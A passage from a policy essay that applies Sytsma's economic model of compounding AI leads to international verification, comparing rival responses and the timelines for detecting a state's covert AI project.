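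The gaps are natural logarithms, so a gap of zero means equality and a gap of 0.25 means the leader is 28% ahead. If investment adjusts quickly, the income gap is the sum of the quality and deployment gaps. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a, b, c and d are each 0.1. A six-month head start then makes the quality and deployment gaps about 0.25 each, so the leader's income is 65% higher than its rival's. Over the next year the quality gap widens by about 0.05 and the deployment gap stays the same, but the widening speeds up later. By these two equations, the leader's income reaches five times its rival's after about nine years and a hundred times after about 17. Sytsma lets the head start fade gradually instead of ending at once, so the leader would reach both levels somewhat sooner.

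A lead can also grow when a is negative. This happens if b × c is greater than the product of the two catch-up rates, because use then produces learning, and learning produces more use, faster than the rival can copy. It can also happen if the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which allows more use and more learning.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead eventually disappeared in 20 to 24% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. With fast investment, the leader's income reached a hundred times its rival's within 20 years in 46% of runs after a 3-month head start and in 62% after a 24-month one. With slow investment, the figures were 39% and 58%.

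He then took the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the weaker side respond once the gap was fivefold. In "full-stack denial", it restricts the leader's hardware growth and access to advanced computing. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often each response prevented the hundredfold gap.

| What drove the lead | Response | Weak | Medium | Strong |
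|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself (1,942 runs) | Denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| | Containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Use and reinvestment (82 runs) | Denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| | Containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Earlier action helped most against self-improving AI. Strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in about 25% of those runs if it began early, and that share fell quickly as the weaker side waited. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than intensity, but his results support this less clearly for leads that came from use and reinvestment. Against those leads, strong denial worked almost equally well across the early starting points, while the success rates of weak and strong denial at a fivefold gap differed by 63 percentage points.

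Sytsma warns that the percentages are not probabilities. He drew the value of *a* at random from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs included self-improving AI by assumption. The upper limit rests on guesses about how much AI research would speed up and how much of the gain rivals would fail to copy. He also assumes that AI works reliably, and leaves out alliances and most political responses.

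A more important difference between a hidden AI and Sytsma's leader is that the leader uses its AI openly. A secret project gives up most of the learning and reinvestment and keeps only the self-improvement loop, which late responses did least to counter.

How fast that loop would run in secret is very uncertain. If the quality gap starts at 0.25 and nobody deploys the AI, then after five years the hidden AI is about 50% better than its rivals if a is 0.1 and about 21 times better if a is 0.5. But Sytsma's equation for quality has no direct term for hardware. If Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate is right, a hidden site with a fixed number of chips would fall far short of the higher figure.

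### The indicators and the model on one timeline

The detection lags from earlier sections can be compared with the model's dates. Most of the lags below start when the state first uses the AI, but those for productivity and exports start only when output changes.

| Time | What an inspector could see | What happens in Sytsma's model |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Mathematical proofs, if the state publishes them | The head start begins |
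| 3 months to 2 years | A patent application (18 months); a five-point rise in national growth (one annual reading) | The head start ends |
| 2 to 3 years | A new chip on sale; registration of a new drug's first human trial | |
| 3.5 years | A two-point rise in national growth | |
| 5 years | A 25% productivity gain in an industry the inspector already suspects; export costs well below the normal learning curve | A quality gap that closes at 0.14 a year has halved |
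| 6.5 years | Five years of citations to a patent | |
| 8.5 years | Evidence from patients that a new drug works | |
| 9 to 10 years | | The illustrative case reaches a fivefold income gap; runs with self-improving AI reach a hundredfold gap, on average |
| 14 years | A one-point rise in national growth | |
| 17 years | | The illustrative case reaches a hundredfold gap |

The only indicators that could appear before the longest head start ends are proofs, patents and a very large rise in national growth. The state can withhold its proofs and patents, and no government could use the AI widely enough to cause that much growth and expect to keep the AI hidden.

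Most of the remaining signs appear before the fivefold gap, so the statistics would usually reveal openly used AI early enough to act. In the illustrative case, the leader's income grows about 5% a year faster than its rival's as soon as the head start ends, and an inspector with honest figures would notice within a year or so. The dates in the middle column may not apply to a secret project. If the state uses its model only for AI research at first, the technology gap may be very large by the time it uses the model elsewhere.

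AI Frontiers makes the same objection to any system that relies on watching a rival. Progress may come in bursts, and a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before other countries understand what has happened. Officials who fear this may decide that waiting for clearer evidence is more dangerous than attacking on weak evidence. Economic indicators would not ease that fear, because they would take years to provide clearer evidence.

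### If advantages spread

Many economists would expect a slower contest. Sytsma summarises their view that advanced AI may transform economies, but rivals can invest, imitate and move resources, so early leads shrink over time, as they have with most general-purpose technologies. On this view, a late finding still matters because the lead is not yet permanent.

Some of the model's runs are examples of this. In the runs where the lead kept growing but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 30% higher than its rival's. If that gap opened steadily, the leader grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster. According to the detection formula, a rise of that size would take about eight years to detect. By then the leader would be about 11% ahead, a large gap but one the rival could still respond to.

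Recent experience with AI also suggests that leads can be short. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same type, which AI Frontiers notes had cost considerably less than leading American models. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, a field with far stricter secrecy, lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949.

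In these cases, however, the rivals were trying to catch up. Countries that obey an agreement have stopped trying, so the ordinary spread of technology does not begin until they discover the violation. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have about half a percent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, so if progress depends mainly on computing power, countries that left the agreement could overtake it quickly. If better algorithms can substitute for computing power, the project might keep its lead, and each year's delay in the evidence would make that lead harder to close.

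Evidence that comes too late to prevent a violation can still deter it. Suppose a hidden AI would keep a country's annual output 1% higher than it would otherwise be, and the country expects to keep the secret for eight years. It would gain about 8% of one year's output. If it sees a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss from a penalty worth more than 16% of a year's output would exceed that gain. Losing trade worth 4% of output a year for a little over four years would be enough. This works on a state that wants to be somewhat richer, but not on one that expects a decisive lead, because that state would not expect anyone to be able to punish it.
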